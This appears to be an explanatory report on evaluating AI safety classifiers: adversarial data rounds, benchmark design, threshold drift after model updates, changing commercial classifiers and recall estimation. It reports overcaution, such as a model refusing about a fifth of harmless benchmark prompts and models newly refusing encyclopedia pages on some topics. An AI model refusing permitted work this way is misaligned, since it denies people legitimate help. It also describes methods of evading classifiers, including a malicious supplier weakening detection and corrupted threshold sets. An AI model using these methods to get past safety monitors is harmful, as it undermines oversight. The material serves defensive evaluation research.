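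The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 74.3% in the first round to 31.1% in the second and 18.3% in the third. Retraining must have contributed to the drop, even if workers were also running out of ideas, because the original classifier marked 83% of the third-round attempts safe and the latest one marked only 19% of them safe. In a further round, workers continued a conversation instead of writing a single message, and 76.8% of attempts succeeded. A sentence that is harmless alone can be offensive as a reply, and the classifiers had never trained on replies.

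The table shows each classifier's F1 on offensive messages:

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 1 | 81.3 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Retrained after round 2 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Retrained after round 3 | 78.0 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The score on Wikipedia comments fell with every round. Between the original and the final classifier, recall on these comments rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means about two and a half times as many false alarms. The workers had looked only for misses, so nobody collected harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flagged.

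In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) looked for both kinds of error in a hate-speech classifier. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits of other entries that reversed the label, for instance by changing the target of an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The researchers put 10% of each round into a test set. They took about half of that set from annotators whose work was not in the training data, after finding that scores dropped substantially on such work.

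The share of entries that the current classifier misclassified fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Between the first and last rounds, it fell from 49.2% to 31.7% for hateful entries and from 64.6% to 23.7% for harmless ones. The paper's text swaps the hateful and harmless figures, but only the order given here fits the number of entries. Vidgen and colleagues believe the annotators became more skilled, in which case the rates understate the classifier's improvement. But annotators wrote the small edits without seeing the classifier's predictions, which may explain part of the drop after the first round.

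Testing every classifier on every round gives a clearer picture. These scores are macro F1, here the average of the F1 for hateful and the F1 for harmless entries:

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of round 1 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Target of round 2 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Target of round 3 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Target of round 4 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

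The last retraining made no clear difference on the third and fourth rounds. The last classifier scored 1.1 points higher than the one before it on the fourth round and 1.1 points lower on the third, and both gaps are about as large as the ordinary variation between training runs. If the team had published only each classifier's score on the round that targeted it, readers would have seen 44.8, 66.1, 77.0 and 76.0, with a slight decline at the end.

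The classifiers also improved on HateCheck, a separate collection of 3,728 short test cases, with accuracy rising from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues warn that this test isn't fully independent, because in the second round they had told annotators to exploit weaknesses much like those HateCheck tests.

Both studies used language models now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The design is still in use, for example in Lenin and colleagues' weekly attacks on HaloGuard.

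### Items chosen because one classifier failed

The zeros in the first table result from how the messages were selected and don't measure how good those classifiers are. Dinan and colleagues kept a message only if the original classifier and the latest one had both missed it, so those two must score zero on that round. In the third round, the classifier retrained after round 2 scores 0.0 and its predecessor scores 32.1, although the newer one scores higher on the first round (79.0 against 71.8). Vidgen and colleagues also kept entries that the classifier got right, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

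Two classifiers might each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful texts, with independent errors. On a test set of the first classifier's 100 misses, the first would have a recall of 0% and the second 90%. If they missed the same texts, both would have a recall of 0%. The gap in recall on such a set depends on how much their errors overlap, so it can't be used to tell which classifier is better.

Keeping only the texts that a classifier appears to get wrong also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 texts have the wrong label, and a classifier gives the correct verdict on 95% of all texts. It makes 49 real errors on the 980 correctly labelled texts. It also appears to make 19 errors on the mislabelled texts, where its verdict is right and the label is wrong. If the developer keeps only these 68 texts, the share with wrong labels rises from 2% to 28%. A perfect classifier would score 72%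 on this set.

Vidgen and colleagues guarded against this by having three to five people check each original entry that fooled the classifier and an expert decide disputed cases. Agreement still fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The later entries were probably closer to the line between hateful and merely hostile, where there may be no single correct label.

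Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, took existing tests of language understanding, not safety, and removed the items that a chosen model found easy. They repeated this with 18 different models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when its own pretrained version was used for the filtering, and none rose. Filtering with stronger models also left more of the items whose labels people had disagreed about.

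Phang and colleagues advise against judging how hard such a set is by the score of the model used to build it. When testing a safety classifier, it would also help to write items against several classifiers and to include texts chosen without looking at any classifier's verdict.

### When more rounds stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether classifiers must keep improving if the rounds continue. Their model makes generous assumptions. There is a fixed population of texts, and some classifier labels all of it correctly. Whatever mixture of texts the developers receive, they can train a classifier that is wrong on at most a share ε of it. The testers can find all of a classifier's errors. Each round then has three steps:

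1. The developers train a classifier on the current mixture.
2. The testers collect its errors on the population.
3. The next mixture combines the original texts and the errors from every round so far, in equal parts.

All the classifiers decide the label of each text by majority vote. If ε is zero, no classifier repeats an earlier one's error, so no two are ever wrong about the same text, and three rounds are enough for a perfect result.

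If ε is above zero, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε². The reasoning is short when the original texts come from the population itself. The first classifier is wrong on at most ε of the texts. The second trains on a mixture that is half original texts and half the first one's errors, so it can be wrong on at most 2ε of either half. Both are therefore wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of the population. The third trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on at most 3ε of each. It shares at most 3ε² with the first classifier and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second. A majority of three is wrong only if two are wrong together, which gives

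error ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

With ε at 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of texts.

Further rounds can't guarantee much more improvement. Shirali and colleagues construct cases where the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow and however the votes are weighted. One reason is forgetting. Each round adds a part to the mixture, so each earlier part makes up a smaller share of it. If ε is 5% and the mixture has 20 equal parts, a classifier could get one whole part wrong and still meet its target.

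This worst case still leaves some room for progress. At an ε of 1%, the floor is 0.00125%, far below the 0.11% guaranteed after three rounds. But in simulations on CIFAR-10 and a set of sentence pairs, the error also levelled off above zero, even though a perfect classifier existed. Runs that started well tended to stay ahead, and extra rounds didn't help the others catch up.

Shirali and colleagues also proved that wrong labels make the results worse. If the share of randomly labelled texts is larger than ε, the errors that testers collect increasingly consist of those texts, which come to make up a substantial part of the mixture. This matters for safety classifiers because people often disagree about borderline texts. A more complex design, which runs three rounds inside each of three larger rounds, lowers the error to the order of ε³, but it needs nine rounds of training and much more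 organisation.

The theory applies only loosely to the two studies above. It guarantees the accuracy of a vote among all the classifiers, but developers usually deploy only the latest one. Like the guarantees for reused test sets, it also assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. The fooling rate that Vidgen and colleagues measured barely changed between the third and fourth rounds. This may look like the stall the theory predicts, but better annotators would have had the same effect.

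### Replacing the whole set

Some organisations replace the test set instead of adding rounds. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company marked as deprecated in January 2025, used 1,000 prompts from ten full-time red-teamers. They wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any model, and the person who selected the final set had not seen any model's responses. This largely avoids the selection bias of the round-by-round design. Scale acknowledges that its red-teamers had practised most on three models, which might have influenced what they wrote.

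*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a newer Scale benchmark, covers threats to national security and public safety. It has 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic, for example a question about the history of a crime instead of a request for a plan to repeat it. Red-teamers wrote the adversarial prompts against a balanced mix of leading models. Three language models judge each response by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. The risk score is the average share of questions that a majority of judges answer "yes".

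These tests score the responses of whole models, not a classifier's verdicts, but the harmless twins would be just as useful for testing a classifier. With twins, the harmless prompts are renewed along with the harmful ones, unlike the small talk in Dinan and colleagues' test. Twins also show when a system gets a low risk score by refusing too much. On Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 but refuses 21.07% of the harmless prompts, while DeepSeek R1 has a risk score of 74.39 and refuses 0.49%.

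Knight and colleagues give the same two models risk scores of 14.09 and 78.05, which differ from the leaderboard's. The leaderboard uses both public and private prompts, so a different mix of prompts may be the reason, but a change in the models or the scoring could also explain it. Anyone quoting a FORTRESS score has to say whether it came from the paper or the leaderboard.

### Practice prompts and hidden prompts

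MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks, keeps its practice and official tests separate. As Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain, the benchmark sends a chatbot single prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and an ensemble of specially trained language models judges the answers. MLCommons' *Technical Users* page lists four forms of the test:

| Form | Prompts | Judge | Results publishable |
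|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, openly licensed | Open | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that practice prompts let developers see what the test is like and improve their systems, while hidden prompts make it harder to overfit to the test. Hiding prompts doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because a developer who keeps running the online practice test can learn what the private judge accepts without seeing any official prompts.

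MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow only official results to be published, require the benchmark's version and language to be stated, and forbid comparing results across versions or languages. The restriction to official results stops companies from advertising their best result from practice runs, and also stops critics from publishing a practice result that casts doubt on an official grade.

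The grades are another reason to compare results only within one version. MLCommons grades systems mostly against a reference system. "Very Good" means fewer than half as many violating responses as the reference, and "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many. If 1% of a system's responses are violations and the reference has 2.5%, the system is "Very Good". If a later version of the benchmark used a better reference with 0.8%, the same system would be only "Good", although its behaviour hadn't changed.

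AILuminate can test models alone or with moderation filters and other guardrails, according to the OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* entry. A developer could therefore run the same model with and without its safety classifier to see how many violations the classifier prevents. This would not measure the classifier's false alarms, because the benchmark's prompts are designed to draw out bad answers.

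### Secrecy and outside checks

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for keeping a benchmark's content private, such as its prompts, correct answers and scoring thresholds, while publishing what it claims to measure and the evidence that it does. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests that it had memorised the older ones. They also warn that a company that runs a private benchmark and sells services to the companies it ranks has a conflict of interest, and that outsiders can't check for favouritism.

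Their compromise works less well for safety classifiers, because the labels stay hidden along with the rest of the content. Outsiders can read a published label policy, but they can't check whether the labellers applied it correctly. When Lenin and colleagues audited their classifier's errors on public benchmarks, they attributed about a fifth to wrong labels. Nobody outside the organisation could do the same audit on a secret set. An organiser can reduce the problem by letting independent reviewers relabel a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing the whole set once a new version replaces it.

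Truong and colleagues point out that testing a commercial system also reveals the hidden prompts to the company, which can log them and later train on them. A publicly downloadable classifier is safer to test because the tester can run it on private computers. With a hosted classifier, the tester has to rely on a contract or treat each use as partial disclosure, even if the organiser limits feedback on scores.

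Keeping a public portion also makes contamination measurable. If the organiser splits the items at random, a classifier should do about equally well on both portions, so a much higher public score suggests that its developers trained on the public items. With 500 harmful texts in each portion and a recall near 90%, a gap of up to about 4 points could be chance, but with 12,000 in each, a gap of 1 point would be suspicious.

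### Keeping scores comparable

When a test set changes, the developer needs to know how much of a change in score comes from the classifier. Suppose version 1 of a classifier had a recall of 90% on the old set. The organiser then replaces the set, and version 2 has a recall of 82% on the new one. The published series falls by 8 points. Running both versions on both sets gives a different picture:

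| | Old set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 90% | 70% |
| Version 2 | 94% | 82% |

Version 2 is better on both test sets. The fall of 8 points combines a 12-point gain from the better classifier, measured on the new set, and a 20-point loss from the harder texts, measured with version 1. It can also be split into a 4-point gain from the better classifier, measured on the old set, and a 12-point loss from the harder texts, measured with version 2. Neither split is the correct one, so a report should give all four numbers. The gain that matters most to a deployer is the one on the set that looks more like their traffic.

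Both gains may be too high. Version 2's developers may have studied version 1's errors on the old set, and the people who built the new set may have selected texts that version 1 missed. A reference classifier that was not used in either process helps with the second problem, under the same assumption as when it helps to separate contamination from difficulty. If its recall falls 14 points, from 88% to 74%, the other 6 points of version 1's 20-point drop would come from the selection, and version 2's real lead on the new set would be nearer 6 points than 12.

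To rerun old classifiers, the developer needs to have saved each one with its threshold and, if it takes its policy at run time, the exact wording of the policy. Outsiders often can't rerun an old version of a commercial service, because the company may have withdrawn it. The organiser therefore has to test the service on both the old and new test sets during the changeover, while that version is still available.

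Another way to link the scores is to reuse some items from one set in the next. Suppose both sets include the same 500 harmful texts, of which version 1 catches 450 and version 2 catches 470. If version 2 catches 30 that version 1 missed and misses 10 that version 1 caught, the gain is 4 points, with a typical error of about 1.3 points. With two separate samples of 500, the typical error would be about 1.7 points, because the samples might also differ in difficulty by chance.

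The shared block should be a random sample of the old set. Using only the hardest items would bring back the selection bias, and using only the easiest would leave little room for improvement. The shared block also becomes less useful over time because developers have had longer to learn it, so the organiser should keep it private and replace part of it each round. MLCommons reuses its 1,200 public demo prompts as the baseline for a draft jailbreak benchmark. Outsiders can easily reproduce this baseline, but developers can also train on it.

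A version number has to cover the texts, the labels, the label policy and any automated judge. If the policy changes, the organiser can label the shared block under both the old and the new rules and score each classifier against both sets of labels. The difference between a classifier's two scores is the effect of the new policy on that block.

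## Measurements of classifiers in use

After a safety classifier goes into service, its supplier may retrain it, the language model whose text it checks may change, or users may send kinds of text that nobody has tested it on. An operator can easily detect some of these changes by rerunning the classifier on stored texts. Finding harmful texts that the classifier has missed is harder, because the operator has to search live traffic, where such texts are rare and unlabelled.

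### Updating the model under a frozen classifier

Shire and Kim set probes' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed while they updated the underlying language model. They used public models of up to 9 billion parameters and didn't study a live service. Each of their 18 main results covers one update tested on one dataset. Each result is an average over five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it.

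They collected the cells in two phases:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Six from a base model to an instruction-following one, one between base models | Four new releases of instruction-following models, five later training steps |
| Prompt format | Raw text | Each model's own chat format, with one exception |
| Datasets | Aegis 2.0 (seven cells), WildGuardMix (two) | WildGuardMix |
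| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| False-positive rate at least doubled | 8 of 9 cells | 2 of 9 cells |
| False-positive rate fell by half or more | None | 1 of 9 cells |

The counts suggest that updates do less damage to models already trained to follow instructions, but much else differed between the two sets of updates, as the table shows. Shire and Kim also chose the second set by a rule they had registered in advance, and the first by no written rule. In both second-phase cells where the rate doubled, the update changed the text around the user's prompt as well as the model. When they read the activations at the end of the formatted prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the rate no longer doubled in either cell. Their experiment can't establish that the difference is real, but it may be, because an anonymous concurrent study they cite found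 smaller threshold drift in models already trained to follow instructions.

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. Recall also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, as it did in all ten cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled.

The one fall, between two releases of Mistral's instruction-following model, is more worrying. Recall dropped from 73.8% to 36.5% while the false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, so an operator who tracked only false alarms would have seen an improvement.

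AUROC hardly registered any of this, because harmful and harmless scores mostly moved together. Suppose a probe flags every prompt that scores 2.5 or more, and an update adds 2 to every score:

| Prompt | Score before | Flagged? | Score after | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 5 | Yes | 7 | Yes |
| Harmful B | 3 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Harmful C | 1 | No | 3 | Yes |
| Harmless D | 2 | No | 4 | Yes |
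| Harmless E | 0 | No | 2 | No |
| Harmless F | −1 | No | 1 | No |
| Harmless G | −2 | No | 0 | No |

The harmful prompt scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, both before and after, so AUROC stays at 0.92. Recall rises from 2/3 to 3/3, and the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1/4. Raising the threshold to 4.5 would restore the original verdicts.

Real updates also stretch or compress the scores, which again leaves their order unchanged. To check how much of the change in the false-positive rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores, Shire and Kim gave the old harmless scores the new mean and standard deviation and recalculated the rate. In the second phase, they did this for 63 combinations of update and model layer. The modelled change in the rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the combinations, compared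 with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. For the 22 combinations where the rate had actually changed, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%, so adjusting for spread helped more in those cases.

### Checking and resetting the threshold

The same idea gives a check that needs no new labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the updated model and calculates the new mean and standard deviation of their scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-positive rate is

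estimated rate = 1 − Φ((T − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is again the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The operator calculates this for the old and the new scores, and raises an alarm if the rate has at least doubled or has fallen by half or more. With an old mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, a 1% threshold sits at 2.33. If the update moves the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated rate becomes about 13%. The shift in the mean alone would have given 9%.

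Shire and Kim tried this and several other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase:

| Check | Damaged combinations it flagged | Undamaged combinations it passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Share of stored prompts over the threshold doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Any significant change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

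Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold works about as well as the formula. Neither is exact, probably in part because only about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts initially exceed a 1% threshold. The last check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also reacts to changes that don't affect the threshold.

If the rate has changed, the operator can choose a new threshold that flags 1% of the stored prompts based on their new scores. This returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells, but it doesn't necessarily restore recall. After the Mistral update with the largest rise, recall at the new threshold was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update, because the probe now separated the prompts slightly less well there.

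Whether the repair works depends on who can change the stored set. A threshold set to flag 1% of 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a few corrupted prompts can determine it. With ten corrupted prompts in the set, the probe with the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts in any first-phase cell.

Recent traffic is a poor substitute for a stored set when choosing a new threshold. An operator could set the threshold so that the probe flags the same share of traffic as before, which also takes no labels. But if harmful prompts grow from 1% to 5% of traffic, this rule raises the threshold, and the probe misses a larger share of them. In Shire and Kim's simulation of that change, recall fell to 21–23% on Aegis 2.0 and to about 32% on WildGuardMix.

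Harmless prompts also can't reveal a loss of recall. Shire and Kim simulated a malicious supplier whose update weakened the detection of one type of harm. In three of five runs against one type, neither the AUROC check nor the estimated-rate check detected the loss. Testing on a private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per type revealed it each time. However, Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attack's results and didn't test it against an attacker who expected it. Such a set still seems worth keeping, because it takes little effort to maintain and measures recall directly.

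### Commercial classifiers that change without notice

A customer of a hosted classifier faces the same problem with less information, because the supplier can change the classifier itself. The best-documented case is Google's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. RealToxicityPrompts, the source of many of the prompts in Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, used Perspective's scores as its labels.

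Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored that collection with the API in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, though the texts and the cut-off were the same. Almost half of the prompts originally scored as toxic no longer were, and only 232 prompts had moved the other way.

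Changes to the Perspective API also affected model rankings on HELM, a public benchmark of language models. HELM used the API to score the toxicity of each model's outputs, and kept those scores as it added new models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, 13 of 37 models had a different share of toxic outputs and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Even though HELM had been running for less than six months, a difference between two models' scores could come entirely from the dates on which they were scored.

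Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark organisers keep a control set and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the organisers should rescore every earlier model or mark the results they can't update. Pozzobon and colleagues also ask suppliers to number their versions. The API's operators announced some changes, but warned that scores could change without an announcement.

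Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that each week sends 3,121 fixed Wikipedia pages to OpenAI's moderation classifier. Every two weeks, it also prompts several language models to repeat the pages. The moderation service offers models under names ending in "latest", which don't identify a version. The researchers dated an older model by sending it inputs whose results an earlier study had recorded. The outputs matched those from July 2024.

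The unannounced changes the team highlights were in the language models' refusals, not in the moderation classifier. For example, GPT-4.1 refused many more pages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing pages about medication abortion that September. The team changed its own procedure in mid-August, when it started shortening long pages and retrying them after a refusal that cited their length. Retrying can only lower the refusal rate, so it doesn't explain the rise in refusals, but it makes the overall rates before and after that date harder to compare.

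Encyclopedia pages are nearly all harmless, so a control set like this one can reveal new false alarms but gives little information about recall. A customer who also wants to detect changes in recall needs to include harmful texts. Saving the scores as well as the verdicts also helps, because scores can drift for months before enough of them cross the threshold for the change to be noticeable in the verdicts.

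A supplier can also withdraw a classifier. Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson for the tools researchers use to measure language models. After the closure, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs with the API, so Pozzobon and colleagues' main remedy will no longer work for it. Researchers who want to link old results to a new classifier need to run the API and the new classifier on the same texts before the API closes.

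### A classifier retrained in production

Some operators deliberately change their classifiers often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter classifier that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells and retrains whenever it finds a new threat. Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, so the company is evaluating its own system.

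A round of retraining starts when staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training texts. The system keeps every text that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. It then trains a new version on these texts and the data from all earlier rounds. It deploys the new version if F1 reaches 95 on the new threat and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Otherwise it trains that version further or generates new data. Each round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process.

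Ming and colleagues report six rounds in detail, covering three new jailbreak techniques and three new types of harmful content. They drew the test sets mainly from real traffic and excluded the seed examples. The table gives F1 on each set, along with the F1 for flagging everything:

| New threat | Harmful and harmless texts | Flagging everything | Last version before training on it | First version after | Version 6 |
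|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak technique 1 | 1,039 and 898 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 2,034 and 1,795 | 69.4 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 128 and 56 | 82.1 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 357 and 399 | 64.2 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Jailbreak technique 2 | 1,260 and 643 | 79.7 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Jailbreak technique 3 | 413 and 497 | 62.4 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

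The gains are too large to be due to chance, and later rounds hardly reduced them. But they probably overstate the improvement in use, because the operator selected test texts partly for the classifier's mistakes. Ming and colleagues describe the sets as harmful texts that the classifier let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged, with some harmless texts written by staff. The sets must also include harmful texts that the classifier caught, since the original version already caught 97.4% of those for the second jailbreak technique. Still, any selection for mistakes lowers the "before" score, as it did in the round-by-round test sets.

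A smaller problem with the "after" scores is that Ming and colleagues seem to have used the test sets to help decide which versions to deploy, since they judge versions against the 95-point bar using the same scores they report. For the first jailbreak technique, they gave a version with an F1 of 92.7 more training, and its F1 rose to 96.7. The bias is probably slight because there were so few decisions. The test sets also exclude the seed examples but may still contain texts that closely resemble them.

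Three more test sets came from published attacks instead of Sangfor's traffic. These contain only harmful texts, so every flag is correct, precision is 100% and F1 can be converted to recall:

recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

Recall on the three sets rose from 60% to 89%, from 70% to 94% and from 56% to 86% between the original version and version 6. This is better evidence that the classifier learned more than the quirks of its own traffic, but the sets contain no harmless texts, so they can't be used to measure false alarms.

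Ming and colleagues also scored every version on six public benchmarks to check whether performance had fallen elsewhere. Over the six rounds, F1 rose by 0.1 to 3.0 points on five benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the sixth, OpenAI Moderation. The fourth round lowered the OpenAI Moderation score by 4.0 points, and the fifth recovered most of the loss. The rule for deploying a version compares it only with the previous one, so the score on an earlier threat could in principle fall by a few points every round without triggering the rule. Comparing each version with the best earlier score as well would prevent this.

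In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, in the sense that the classifier passed its test. Staff took over the other after the system failed twice. The 15 include only threats that somebody noticed, through customers' complaints, internal attacks, published research or a search of the traffic. Ming and colleagues don't estimate what share of all harmful traffic the classifier catches, which would require looking at texts that it let through.

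### Estimating recall from live traffic

Operators can measure a classifier's precision in use quite easily by reviewing a sample of the texts it flagged and counting how many are harmful. A refusal rate, like the one Cunningham and colleagues published for Anthropic's classifiers, is even easier to measure because it requires no review. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to find the harmful texts the classifier missed among a far larger number of harmless ones.

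Suppose a classifier reads a million responses and flags 5,000, of which reviewers estimate that 2,000 are harmful. They also read 2,000 responses drawn at random from the 995,000 that it passed, and find one harmful response. Then

missed responses ≈ 995,000 × (1 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 498

recall ≈ 2,000 ÷ (2,000 + 498) ≈ 80%

Finding one harmful response in a sample of 2,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0013% to 0.28% for the true rate. The classifier could therefore have missed between 13 and about 2,770 harmful responses, which puts its recall between 42% and 99%. The recall estimate would have been 100% if the reviewers had found no harmful responses, and 67% if they had found two.

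Uncertainty about the flagged responses affects recall much less. If the reviewers had read 500 of the 5,000 and found 200 harmful, the estimate of 2,000 harmful responses would be accurate to within about 215. With the number of misses held at 498, recall would range only from 78% to 82%. The false-positive rate is also well determined, at about 0.3%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless.

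To estimate a recall of 80% to within 5 points, the reviewers would need to find about 40 misses, which would take a random sample of roughly 80,000 responses. They could instead read 2,000 responses a month for a year, which would turn up about 12 misses if the rate stayed the same and narrow the interval to roughly 70% to 89%. But that estimate would be an average over the year, and for a classifier retrained as often as Sangfor's, it would combine results from many versions.

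False misses caused by reviewers' mistakes can also outnumber the real ones. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, a sample of 2,000 with one real miss will also contain two false ones on average. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. Reviewers can also overlook harmful responses, which makes the count of misses too low. This error is harder to correct because nobody rereads the responses marked harmless.

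**Targeted sampling.** Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by reading more of the responses that are likely to be harmful, such as those that scored just below the threshold or that a different classifier flagged. Suppose 10,000 of the passed responses scored close to the threshold and the other 985,000 scored lower. The reviewers read 1,000 from each group and find 40 harmful responses in the first and none in the second. They estimate that the classifier missed 400 harmful responses near the threshold, with a 95% interval of about 290 to 540. If it missed nothing else, its recall is 83%, with an interval of 79% to 87%.

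That narrow interval depends on the assumption that low-scoring responses are harmless. Finding no harmful responses in a sample of 1,000 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 0.3%. In a group of 985,000, that rate would mean nearly 3,000 more misses and would lower recall to about 37%. The assumption is least likely to hold for new kinds of attack, which can score low because the classifier was not trained on anything like them.

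Reviewers therefore need to give every response a known, nonzero chance of selection and weight each miss by one divided by that chance. In the example, a miss near the threshold counts as 10 and a miss in the other group counts as 985. This keeps the estimate correct on average even if the score predicts harm poorly, but a single low-scoring miss then changes the result a great deal. Targeting reduces uncertainty only to the extent that harmful responses are where reviewers look most.

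Searches meant only to find new threats can ignore these weights. Sangfor's system turns each conversation into an embedding and measures its average distance from the ten most similar training texts. It keeps conversations whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the same measure among the training texts, groups them by similarity, and sends groups of at least 30 to staff. This is a sensible way to find a whole category that the classifier has never learned. It can't measure recall, because harmful texts that resemble the training data or fall in groups of fewer than 30 never reach staff.
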